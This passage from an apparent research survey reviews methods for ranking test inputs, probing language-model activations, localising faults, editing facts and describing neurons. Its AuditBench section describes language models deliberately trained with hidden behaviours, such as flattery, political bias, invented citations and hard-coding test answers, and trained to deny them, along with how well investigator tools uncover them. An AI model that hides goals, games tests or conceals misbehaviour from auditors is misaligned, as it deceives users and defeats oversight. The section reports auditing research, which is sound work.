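Maximum probability did as well as DeepGini, and Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between the simple output scores. On the film reviews, which have only two labels, the results are identical because a higher maximum probability always means a lower DeepGini score, so both produce the same ranking.

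The corrupted inputs make this a fairer test than earlier ones that used adversarial images. Many attacks change an image only until a wrong label just overtakes the right one, which leaves two labels with similar probabilities, and output scores detect this easily. Attacks can also favour internal scores, which did far better in *ActGraph* on an attack that produces high-confidence errors. A result on attacked inputs may therefore reflect the attack more than the ranking method.

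DSA was more competitive for choosing new training data. When Weiss and Tonella retrained the film review model with inputs from the corrupted set, inputs chosen with DSA raised accuracy on corrupted reviews by 0.48 points more than randomly chosen inputs did, compared with 0.37 points for inputs chosen with DeepGini. Across all the retraining experiments, DSA and the simple output scores did not differ significantly. Surprise scores work best for finding unusual inputs, and retraining can benefit from inputs that are unlike the existing training data even if the network already classifies them correctly.

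### Mixed results for models that analyse code

Asgari and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with 17 language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to classify code. The models detect clones (two pieces of code that do the same thing), security vulnerabilities, or technical debt (code that its developers have marked as needing improvement). Asgari and colleagues compared four output scores with LSA, DSA and MDSA, and let the tester label 200 inputs.

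One of the two goals was to estimate a model's accuracy. The best strategies for this divided the inputs into groups that covered the whole range of a score, then sampled at random from each group. Over all tasks and budgets, LSA and MDSA gave the most accurate estimates, but the improvement was small. For technical debt, the typical error of the estimate was 3.4 percentage points with random sampling, 2.8 with the best strategy using maximum probability as the score, and 2.5 with the same strategy using LSA or MDSA.

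The other goal was to find errors. Most strategies for this draw inputs at random, but make those with high scores more likely to be chosen. The table shows the number of errors among the 200 labelled inputs, using the best strategy for each score, with the spread in brackets.

| Task | Random | DeepGini | Margin | LSA | MDSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 40.6 (34.5) | 84.5 (4.8) | 91.5 (8.1) | 70.8 (66.6) | 84.5 (55.2) | 96.8 (78.5) |
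| Technical debt | 79.8 (25.5) | 102.5 (16.0) | 101.9 (19.5) | 113.3 (39.4) | 108.5 (38.4) | 126.2 (54.0) |
| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 (17.4) | 95.2 (9.0) | 94.5 (7.7) | 80.9 (18.0) | 79.9 (17.7) | 81.8 (16.3) |

According to the paper's abstract, output scores are effective for finding errors early, while scores based on internal representations are more reliable for estimating accuracy. That fits the vulnerability results and the overall rankings, in which margin and maximum probability came first for finding errors. But it leaves out technical debt, which accounts for nine of the 17 models and where all three surprise scores found more errors than any output score.

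The type of model may explain this exception. Seven of the nine technical debt models can assign several labels to the same piece of code, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. A small margin between the top two labels may then mean that both apply, not that the prediction is uncertain. Surprise scores may therefore have done better because the output scores were weaker than usual.

DSA's narrow lead on clone detection appears to hide wide variation between models. Asgari and colleagues label their figures as medians, but the figures match averages over the models. For random selection on technical debt, the models' accuracies imply an average of 79.3 errors and a median of 65.3. The reported spreads match standard deviations between models. If these are averages and standard deviations, DSA found at most about 51 errors in one of the three clone detection models, whereas margin found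 at least 82 in each, so margin would be the safer choice for a tester with a single model.

The choice of strategy adds to the uncertainty, because a tester cannot know in advance which one will work best. DeepEST, which chooses each input partly by how similar its score is to those of inputs already selected, ranked first overall for finding errors. On technical debt, it found 119.3 errors with DSA and 102.5 with DeepGini. On vulnerabilities, it found 95.2 with DeepGini but only 74.9 with DSA, slightly fewer than random choice.

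### Measuring the added gain

Li, Ma and Wang directly measured the gain from internal signals on the two cybersecurity tasks from the previous section, which were recalling catalogue numbers and answering multiple-choice questions. They tested two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their baseline combines five kinds of information that a tester can get without hidden activations:

- the answer itself, meaning the catalogue numbers or the chosen letter
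- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generating it, such as token probabilities and whether repeated answers agree
- the prompt

A separate classifier turns each of these into a risk score, and another classifier combines the five scores. Li, Ma and Wang then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on the hidden activations, and tested the method with and without it on the same answers.

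| Model and task | Output only | Hidden only | Both | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the hidden activations contained information that the baseline lacked. But the probe's own AUROC is a poor guide to the size of the gain, because the probe scored highest on the recall task, where it added least.

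One reason is that AUROC cannot exceed 1, so no signal could have added more than 0.0111 to Qwen's baseline of 0.9889 on recall. The hidden activations added 0.0016, about 14% of that. On multiple choice, where the baseline was much lower, they added 0.0289, or 16% of the possible gain. By this measure, they were almost equally useful on both tasks. But the small absolute gain on recall still means that using them moves few additional errors to the front of a tester's ranking.

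Improving the probe helped little when the baseline was already strong. Li, Ma and Wang turned each catalogue number into a separate statement that the number exists, then read the activations for that statement. This raised the probe's AUROC on Qwen's recall answers from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe to the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

### The gain depends on the baseline

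A hidden signal appears to add more when the baseline is weaker, so the gain alone can favor a worse detector. When Li, Ma and Wang left out the signals from generating the answer, the gain on multiple choice rose to 0.257 for Qwen and 0.222 for Llama, but the combined scores fell from 0.849 to 0.825 for Qwen and from 0.806 to 0.782 for Llama.

Internal signals can add less when the baseline includes more of the output. For the multiple-choice questions, the baseline at first contained only the text of the chosen option. Llama usually explained its choice, and including the full response reduced its added gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen mostly gave just a letter, so its gain hardly changed.

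Even the full baseline may have been too weak. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation signals alone reached an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the 0.820 of all five kinds of information together, so the second classifier evidently did not combine them perfectly. Adding everything else, including the hidden activations, to the generation signals raised the AUROC by 0.023, compared with the 0.029 gain over the full baseline.

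Experiments on other tasks have produced similar gains. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on two Qwen3 models that wrote out long chains of reasoning to solve hard mathematics problems. The probes predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided beforehand that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden activations, and neither probe led by that much. Adding the probe to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. The text features did not include token probabilities, so the probe might add less to a classifier that used everything available from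 the output.

In one analysis in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding hidden activations to the model's token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.153. The gain fell to about 0.05 when the baseline also included a few simple features of the question. Much of the useful information in the activations was probably about which questions were hard.

The same study also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty could not help predict which answer was right. A probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%, about the same as guessing. With so few pairs, the 74% figure is imprecise, but it suggests that hidden activations may be more useful for choosing between answers to one question than for ranking different questions.

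Internal signals can seem to add more than they do when the comparison leaves out a simple feature of the output. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to describe photographs and looked for objects that the models mentioned but that were not there. Five detectors that read internal signals had average AUROCs between 73% and 81%, and two output scores reached 70% and 72%. However, the position of a word in the description reached 80% by itself, because models invent more objects towards the end.

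Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether the detectors depended on position by deleting the sentences before an object and measuring how far its risk score fell. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object's position roughly the same. Two of the detectors measure attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on the image and on earlier words. In one of the models, position, which a tester could find by counting words, accounted for 93% of the fall in one of these detectors and 98% in the other.

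Chen, Yang and colleagues also found that adding a weak score can help. When they added the two output scores to a combination of internal detectors, a measure of how well the ranking put errors near the top improved by 7.6%. The output scores were the worst detectors individually, but they missed different errors from the internal detectors.

### Ranking prompts from their text alone

A tester may not need the model's activations if the text of the inputs already predicts where the model fails. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) studies language models that give unsafe answers to a prompt only some of the time. If a prompt leads to an unsafe answer 1% of the time, five answers have a 95% chance of all being safe, while 150 answers have a 78% chance of including at least one unsafe answer. Generating 150 answers to every prompt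 takes a lot of compute, so the tester wants to know which prompts to test that many times.

Broadwater and Broadwater collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, and an automated judge marked each answer safe or unsafe. They trained a ranking model on these results. Its inputs were 35 simple features of the prompt's text, such as length and readability, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The embedding came from a separate OpenAI model, so the method didn't use the activations or token probabilities of the model under test.

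The ranking was tested on prompts that had produced no unsafe answers in the first five attempts, using 150 new answers per prompt. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.0% of these prompts produced an unsafe answer, compared with 40.8% of the highest-ranked tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 3.8% and 7.1%. The highest-ranked tenth therefore contained 2.54 and 1.87 times as many failing prompts as a random tenth would be expected to contain. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.40 and 1.68 times.

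The method still needs more than 28,000 judged answers for each model, and the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether activations would improve the ranking, but their results fit those for image classifiers, where much of the benefit of comparing an input with its neighbours came from a separate network's representation of the images.

### When is internal access worth its cost?

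The value of adding internal signals depends first on what a label costs. Suppose a tester labels 1,000 inputs in DeepGini's order and finds 400 errors. With small budgets, FAST found about 14% more errors than output scores did, which would mean 56 extra errors here. To find 56 more with DeepGini, the tester would have to label at least another 140 inputs. At $1 per label, avoiding those 140 labels would save $140, which would hardly pay for an engineer's time to set up FAST. If a medical specialist charges $50 per label, it would save $7,000, and the extra computing takes only a few minutes.

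How much internal signals add also depends on how good the output is. The case for using them is strongest when the output has no usable probabilities, as in a network that predicts a steering angle, or when raising one probability does not lower the others, as in the technical debt models. The case is also strong when the tester expects altered inputs that make the network confidently wrong. For ordinary inputs and a classifier that gives a single answer, no result so far justifies replacing the output score with an internal one. The methods that improved on DeepGini for ordinary images, such as FAST and nearest neighbour smoothing, use hidden activations to correct the output probabilities and then apply an output score.

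A tester should first try adding signals that are easier to obtain than hidden activations. These include the length and wording of the answer, features of the input, agreement between repeated answers, and a comparison with an altered copy of the input. That comparison accounted for most of NSS's lead over DeepGini. If these signals bring the ranking close to the ceiling, hidden activations can add little.

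A tester who has the activations can use a labelled sample to measure how much they add, but the sample has to be large. With 1,750 multiple-choice questions, 318 of which Qwen got wrong, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's gain of 0.029 ran from 0.019 to 0.039. Because such intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, the interval would be three times as wide with about 200 questions, and the tester could not tell a gain of this size from zero.

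## Do internal signals show a developer what is wrong?

A good ranking gives a developer a list of inputs that the network gets wrong, such as images of horses that a classifier mistakes for cats. To repair the network, the developer may also want to know which neurons or weights are responsible and what the failing inputs have in common. These three problems need separate answers and separate checks, although papers often treat them as one task, debugging.

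| Task | Possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the inputs that fail | "Label these 200 photographs first" | Label them and count the errors |
| Find the part responsible | "Neuron 17 causes these errors" | Change neuron 17 and see whether the errors go away |
| Say what went wrong | "The network takes horses in stables for cats" | Collect new photographs of horses in stables and in fields, and compare the error rates |

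A ranking method only needs a signal that correlates with errors. If the network often fails on photographs taken in stables, a neuron that responds to straw is useful for ranking them, even if it has no effect on the network's answer. TPFL's suspicion score, for example, can rank inputs well without identifying the cause of any error. A developer can also discover the problem with stables by looking at the photographs, without knowing which neurons are involved.

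A network that gives a wrong answer may not contain a faulty part for a developer to find. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) raise this doubt in *Arachne*, even though the paper presents a method for repairing networks. A programmer puts a bug into a particular line of code, whereas a trained network's errors emerge, and developers expect some of them.

### Retraining does not show which neuron was to blame

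Many studies add the selected failures to the training data, retrain the network and report the gain in accuracy. NSS produced larger gains than DeepGini or random choice in most such tests. This is evidence that NSS chose useful images, but not that the sensitive neurons were defective.

Retraining updates every weight w in the network by the same rule:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error on the training images and η is the step size. The rule uses the images and their labels, but not the list of neurons the tester used to choose them. If DeepGini, which does not single out any neurons, selected the same images as NSS, the same retraining procedure would produce the same network.

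A better test would retrain only the blamed weights and compare the result with retraining an equal number of randomly chosen weights. The revised version of *Arachne* describes a comparison method that retrains only the blamed weights, but it does not include the comparison with random ones.

Retraining can also break predictions that were already right. Sohn and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images of birds that a network had classified as deer and tried to correct five at a time. Retraining corrected 75% of these images on average, compared with 44% for Arachne. But only 20% of the retraining runs corrected at least one image without breaking any of 200 correct predictions, compared with 80% of Arachne's runs.

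### DeepFault: which neurons look suspicious?

DeepFault scores how suspicious each neuron is by how often it is active during errors. Altering images to make the most suspicious neurons more active often caused errors. From this, Eniser and colleagues conclude that these neurons' weights are insufficiently trained, which is a stronger claim than ranking test inputs requires.

But making a working neuron more active can also cause errors. Suppose a neuron responds to manes and correctly supports "horse". If someone alters a photograph of a cat to make this neuron highly active, the alteration may cause the network to answer "horse" even though nothing is wrong with the neuron.

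The suspicion formulas also give different locations for the problem. In one CIFAR-10 network, Tarantula placed most of the suspicious neurons in later layers, while D* placed most of them in early ones. Making Tarantula's ten most suspicious neurons more active lowered accuracy on the altered images to 62%, compared with 92% for D* and 91% for random neurons. Eniser and colleagues take this as a sign that Tarantula found the right neurons. But they note that later layers have more influence on the final decision, so Tarantula may have found influential neurons rather than defective ones. They spread the random neurons over the layers in a similar way, which reduces this concern, but neurons within a layer may still differ in influence.

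### What would a causal test look like?

A more direct test is to change the suspected neuron on inputs that the network already gets wrong and see whether the errors disappear. Even this can mislead. Recall the three-neuron network that scored a photograph 2.2 for "cat" and 1.4 for "horse", and suppose that the photograph shows a horse. Any of these changes would correct the prediction:

- removing neuron 2, which gives 1.0 for cat and 1.8 for horse
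- tripling the activation of neuron 3, which gives 3.4 for cat and 4.2 for horse
- adding 0.9 to the constant for "horse", which gives 2.2 for cat and 2.3 for horse

One successful change therefore does not show that the developer has found the faulty part. The network may rely on neuron 2 to recognise real cats, in which case removing it would make the network misclassify many of them as horses.

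A convincing test needs several controls. The developer should choose the neurons using one set of errors and test them on other errors of the same kind, count the correct predictions that changing the neurons breaks, and repeat the experiment with random neurons from the same layer. Ideally, the random neurons should influence the output about as much as the suspected ones. Otherwise, the suspected neurons may seem responsible for the errors only because they have more influence on the output in general.

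### Arachne: changing the suspected weights

Arachne comes closer to such a test because it changes the weights it blames. It looks for weights that score highly on two measures over the failing inputs:

- the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes with the weight
- the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the activation it receives

Arachne keeps a weight unless another weight has both a larger gradient and a larger impact. For example, if three weights have a gradient and impact of (5, 1), (3, 4) and (2, 3), it drops the third because the second has larger values for both. It then tries many combinations of new values for the remaining weights and scores each combination on how well it corrects the failing inputs and preserves correct predictions.

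The forward impact passes the rescaling test, but the gradient fails it because the gradient grows in proportion to the neuron's activation. Arachne may therefore identify different weights as faulty in two networks that produce identical outputs.

In the revised paper, the researchers tested Arachne's search for suspicious weights by creating a defect: they added noise to a random weight until at least 0.1% of the test predictions changed. They checked how highly Arachne ranked that weight, and repeated the test 30 times. For a Fashion-MNIST network, Arachne reached an AUROC of 0.9945, compared with 0.9237 for gradients alone and 0.4726 for a random order.

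An AUROC of 0.9945 is much better than chance, but the network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and about 79,400 weights, so roughly 440 other weights still ranked ahead of the altered one on average. The test also favoured methods that use gradients, because the researchers altered only weights with an above-average gradient. A single damaged weight may also be easier to find than the cause of an ordinary error, which can involve many weights.

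Nobody knows the locations of ordinary errors, so for these the paper measured only whether changing the chosen weights helped. The table shows averages over 30 runs on a CIFAR-10 network. In each run, Arachne tried to correct a random tenth of the misclassified test images by changing about 12 weights.

| How the weights were chosen | Targeted errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Net change in correct predictions |
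|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14 |
| Gradients alone | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103 |
| At random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9 |

(The paper's text gives 0.3% for the broken predictions in the top row, but only the table's 3.1% fits the net loss.)

Arachne's weights clearly had more effect on the errors than random weights did. But changing them made the network slightly less accurate, while changing random weights made it slightly more accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell with all three methods, least with random weights. Arachne produced the best net result only on traffic signs, with a gain of about 7 correct predictions, compared with 5 for random weights.

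Arachne did better when it targeted a single type of error. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the number of cats mistaken for dogs by 83% in the images used for the repair and by 71% in new ones. In an experiment in the first version of the paper, the repaired network labelled more images as cats, which corrected many cats but mislabelled some dogs that had been classified correctly. This suggests that such repairs move the boundary between two labels. That can be useful if one error is more serious than the other, but it does not mean that the changed weights were defective.

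### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers have studied how location relates to repair most closely in language models, where they try to change a single fact. To locate a fact, they often use causal tracing. They record the model's activations on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They run the sentence again with noise added to the name, so that "Seattle" becomes less likely, and restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Seattle" back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

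In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer that causal tracing points to is also the best layer to edit. They edited facts at different layers and compared the results with causal tracing. Tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. The layer they edited predicted success far better than how strongly tracing pointed to it. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success was related to the tracing results in only one of these, and even there the choice of layer mattered much more.

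This is possible because information passes through many layers before it reaches the output. An edit in one layer can override what another layer contributes, just as a change to neuron 3 can cancel the effect of neuron 2. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that many studies confirm a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. This check does not show that the edit was necessary or that it worked better than an edit elsewhere.

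Later work has both strengthened and qualified this result. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2024), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. In one example, the best edits at random locations were as effective as retraining the full model, so a successful edit was almost no evidence for the location. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, is more favourable to localisation. They distinguish components whose activations can restore the output from components that look up the fact. Editing the lookup components produced changes that held up better when they rephrased the question and were harder to undo with further training.

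The two findings are compatible, because causal tracing may be a poor guide to editing while a more detailed account of how the model retrieves a fact is a better one. The comparison also depends on what the developer wants from an edit, since two edits can work equally well on the original question but differ on rephrased ones.

### Describing neurons in words

Even if a developer finds the right neuron, "neuron 17" explains little unless someone can say what it responds to. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a neuron's activity with images in which people have outlined about 1,200 concepts, such as dogs, wheels and stripes. For each neuron, it marks the parts of the images where the activation is in the top 0.5%, and measures their overlap with each concept:

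overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

If the overlap exceeds 0.04, a low threshold, the neuron counts as a detector for that concept. Suppose a neuron is highly active over 100 square centimetres of the images, the outlined dogs cover 300, and the two regions share 40. The overlap is 40/360 = 0.11, so the neuron counts as a dog detector, even though 60% of the area where it is highly active is outside the dogs and it misses 87% of the dog area.

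Some of these descriptions do match what the neurons contribute to the network's output. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues removed four neurons, including detectors for snow and mountain tops, from a network that recognises scenes. The network became much worse at recognising ski resorts but hardly worse at other scenes.

Network Dissection can only use concepts that someone has outlined in advance. A later method, by Hernandez and colleagues, writes a short description instead. It collects the image regions X that activate a neuron most, and chooses the description d that maximises

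log p(d | X) − log p(d)

The first term measures how well the description fits these regions, and the second penalises descriptions that would fit many neurons. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.1 for neurons in general, while "beaks of birds" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.005. The scores are log 3 = 1.1 and log 20 = 3.0, so the method chooses "beaks of birds", even though "animals" is more probable for these regions.

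Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

A high score does not guarantee an accurate description either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons. The first test checked whether a neuron was active for all the texts that fitted its description and for no others, and the descriptions had high error rates. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model used the concept, and found little or no effect.

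Part of the problem is that methods often write a description from the strongest activations, while the network also uses moderate ones. A neuron can also have several unrelated meanings. Sparse autoencoders try to get around this by describing directions instead of neurons. They approximate a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction. On any given input, most of the strengths are zero. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these directions may match recognisable things better than single neurons do.

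But the dictionary is itself trained and has known flaws. Barez and colleagues list several, including directions that are never active, duplicates, and directions that change with the random start of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random start, and found that just 30% of the directions matched. A developer who blames an error on one of these directions might not find it again after retraining the autoencoder, even though the language model has not changed.

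### NSGen: turning neurons into a readable path

NSGen combines neuron descriptions with contributions to show how a prediction came about. Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, object that coverage measures cannot tell a tester which patterns in an image led to a failure. NSGen creates new test images in four steps:

1. Describe each neuron with Hernandez and colleagues' method, using the 15 images that activate it most.
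2. Alter a test image, for example by rotating it or changing its style. In each of several layers (five for ResNet-50), find the neuron that contributes most to the prediction, both for the original and for the altered image.
3. Put the predicted labels and the neuron descriptions into a sentence for each image, such as "a photo of a cat with whiskers, striped fur".
4. Use a language-and-image model called CLIP to measure how similar the two sentences are. If the similarity is below a limit, keep the altered image and use it as a starting point for further changes.

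NSGen measures each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients. This method gradually changes an empty image into the real one and adds up the neuron's effect on the prediction along the way.

NSGen found between 21.4% and 61.2% more faults than the best existing coverage measure. This supports using it to generate tests, but does not show that its sentences describe the network's reasoning correctly. The sentences also contain the predicted labels, so a change from "cat" to "dog" makes them less similar even if all the neuron descriptions stay the same. Part of the gain could therefore come from the network's output.

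The descriptions are general, so they may be wrong for a particular photograph. If a neuron responds to both whiskers and shiny car fronts, the method might call it "whiskers" and put that word into the sentence for a photograph of a car. A tester could check the description for a given photograph by covering the whiskers, or whatever else seems to activate the neuron, and seeing whether the neuron's contribution falls.

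### Grouping failures without naming a neuron

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues present HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2021). HUDD starts with images that the network is known to get wrong and uses relevance propagation to calculate how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer. This gives a heatmap for each image and layer. HUDD then groups images with similar heatmaps, chooses the layer that gives the most compact groups, and shows the groups to an engineer, who has to describe the problem in words.

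For example, a network that judges where a driver is looking might fail on 60 photographs. If an engineer groups these by neuron relevance, one group may consist mostly of nearly closed eyes and another of eyes looking towards the boundary between "left" and "top left". The engineer can recognise each pattern without knowing what any neuron represents. Rescaling a neuron does not change its relevance, so it does not change the groups.

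Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on networks for cars. Some of the images came from simulators, so they could check whether the images in a group shared a setting such as gaze angle. They report that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error. HUDD also selected new images similar to each group for labelling. Retraining on these images improved accuracy more than existing methods.

A shared feature is only a possible cause of the failures. If most of the photographs in a group show nearly closed eyes, they may also have been taken in bright sunlight, which made the drivers squint. To find out which feature causes the failures, the engineer needs photographs of nearly closed eyes in normal light and of open eyes in sunlight. HUDD also needs labelled failures, so a tester has to rank and label inputs before using it, and it cannot group errors that nobody has found.

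### Do explanations help people find planted defects?

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a defect in a model, because they then know what the explanation should reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of defects in image classifiers. For example, they gave training images the wrong labels, replaced trained weights with random ones, or paired each dog breed with a particular background. They then checked whether heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, revealed the defects.

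The heatmaps could show that a network relied on the background, but they could not reliably identify wrongly labelled training images. Some methods produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights of the later layers with random values. These methods change how gradients are usually calculated backward through the network, so the result depends very little on the later layers. A developer could therefore see a heatmap with a convincing outline of a dog even when the network can no longer recognise dogs.

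Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether dog classifiers were ready for sale, showing them images, predictions and heatmaps. The participants failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on the models' output, checking whether the predicted labels were right.

Unlike the researchers in the background test, a developer usually does not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, studies this harder case. They trained networks to rely on a planted signal, such as a small tag or a blurred background, and tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a network uses a given concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

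None of them worked well when the user did not know about the planted signal, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. If the test images contain no tag, a heatmap cannot highlight one. Someone who suspects a tag can add one to the images and watch the prediction change, but then the explanation has contributed little to finding the problem. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a network relied on a planted signal when it did not.

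These experiments tested explanations of images and training data more than descriptions of hidden neurons. They still set a useful standard, which is that an explanation has to lead people to a defect they would otherwise have missed, not just look plausible.

### AuditBench: can an automated investigator find a hidden behaviour?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to language models in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

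Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. To teach the models to hide it, the researchers trained some only on answers that concealed the behaviour, and also showed others confessions as examples of what to avoid. The models that were shown confessions were harder to investigate.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each tool. The table gives success rates for some of the tools.

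| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sends messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes what a user might say, in many situations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The model has to continue many given beginnings of an answer | 51.6% |
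| Honesty steering | Changes the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to hidden activations. Their advantage came mainly from the helper model. When the investigator had to write its own openings, they scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools read or changed the model's activations. With the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 points for the conversation-trained models. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any group.

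Activation oracles were among the better internal tools. An oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Sheshadri and colleagues collected activations from 50 prompts and asked the oracle about each word or part of a word five times. The investigator did better with the oracle's answers than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

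One of these was a bias against AI regulation. In the easiest group of models, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Internal signals can therefore point an investigator to something that conversation rarely reveals. However, the investigator also found it in 15 attempts with assisted text completion and 15 with assisted prefilling. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, no internal tool helped, but the investigator succeeded with assisted user sampling in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 on another.

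### Why a useful clue may not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence by themselves did not always help the investigator. One hidden behaviour was writing programs that pass a set of tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder gave a relevant clue by finding directions related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for stored answers.

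A tool can also distract the investigator. Honesty steering, for example, often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on these. Chat evidence can mislead it too. Summaries of conversations with one model described the model's growing enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for flattery.

A developer with a list of suspicious neurons would face the same difficulty, because checking whether a clue fits a known defect is much easier than thinking of the defect. A stronger investigator might make better use of the internal tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the need for a helper model may shrink as agents improve. They also warn that a behaviour trained into a model on purpose may leave clearer traces than a defect that develops by itself, which would make their models easier to investigate than real ones.

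Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar test from 2025, in which three of four teams of people found a language model's hidden objective. But four teams are too few to show how much any one tool helped.

### How reliable are the tests of automated investigators?

Some researchers now use language-model agents to explain the parts of other models, and evaluate the agents by comparing their explanations with published ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 to see whether this comparison can be trusted. They gave it the components that earlier studies had found were involved in six tasks, such as working out who receives a gift in a sentence. For each component, the agent designed its own experiments, using an average of 14 tool calls, and described what the component does. GPT-5 then matched these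 descriptions to those in the original studies.

The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which the same model, Claude, received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one go. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. In such cases, a correct description is not evidence that the agent learned anything from its experiments.

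The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had described one component of the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent did not consistently find this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous word or part of a word received the most attention in only 42% of them. An evaluation based on the published description would have marked the agent's finding as a mistake.

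AuditBench avoids some of these problems because its researchers know which behaviours they planted. But it also scores only the final guesses. With ten guesses, an investigator may name a common behaviour such as flattery without good evidence, so the 35.5% success rate with chat alone is a better baseline than zero.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer, so it works for models that nobody has studied before. If an agent gives two components the same description, exchanging them should barely change the model's behaviour. The test can reveal when an agent has grouped unlike components together, but it cannot confirm that the description is correct, since two components may be interchangeable even if the agent has misunderstood what both do.
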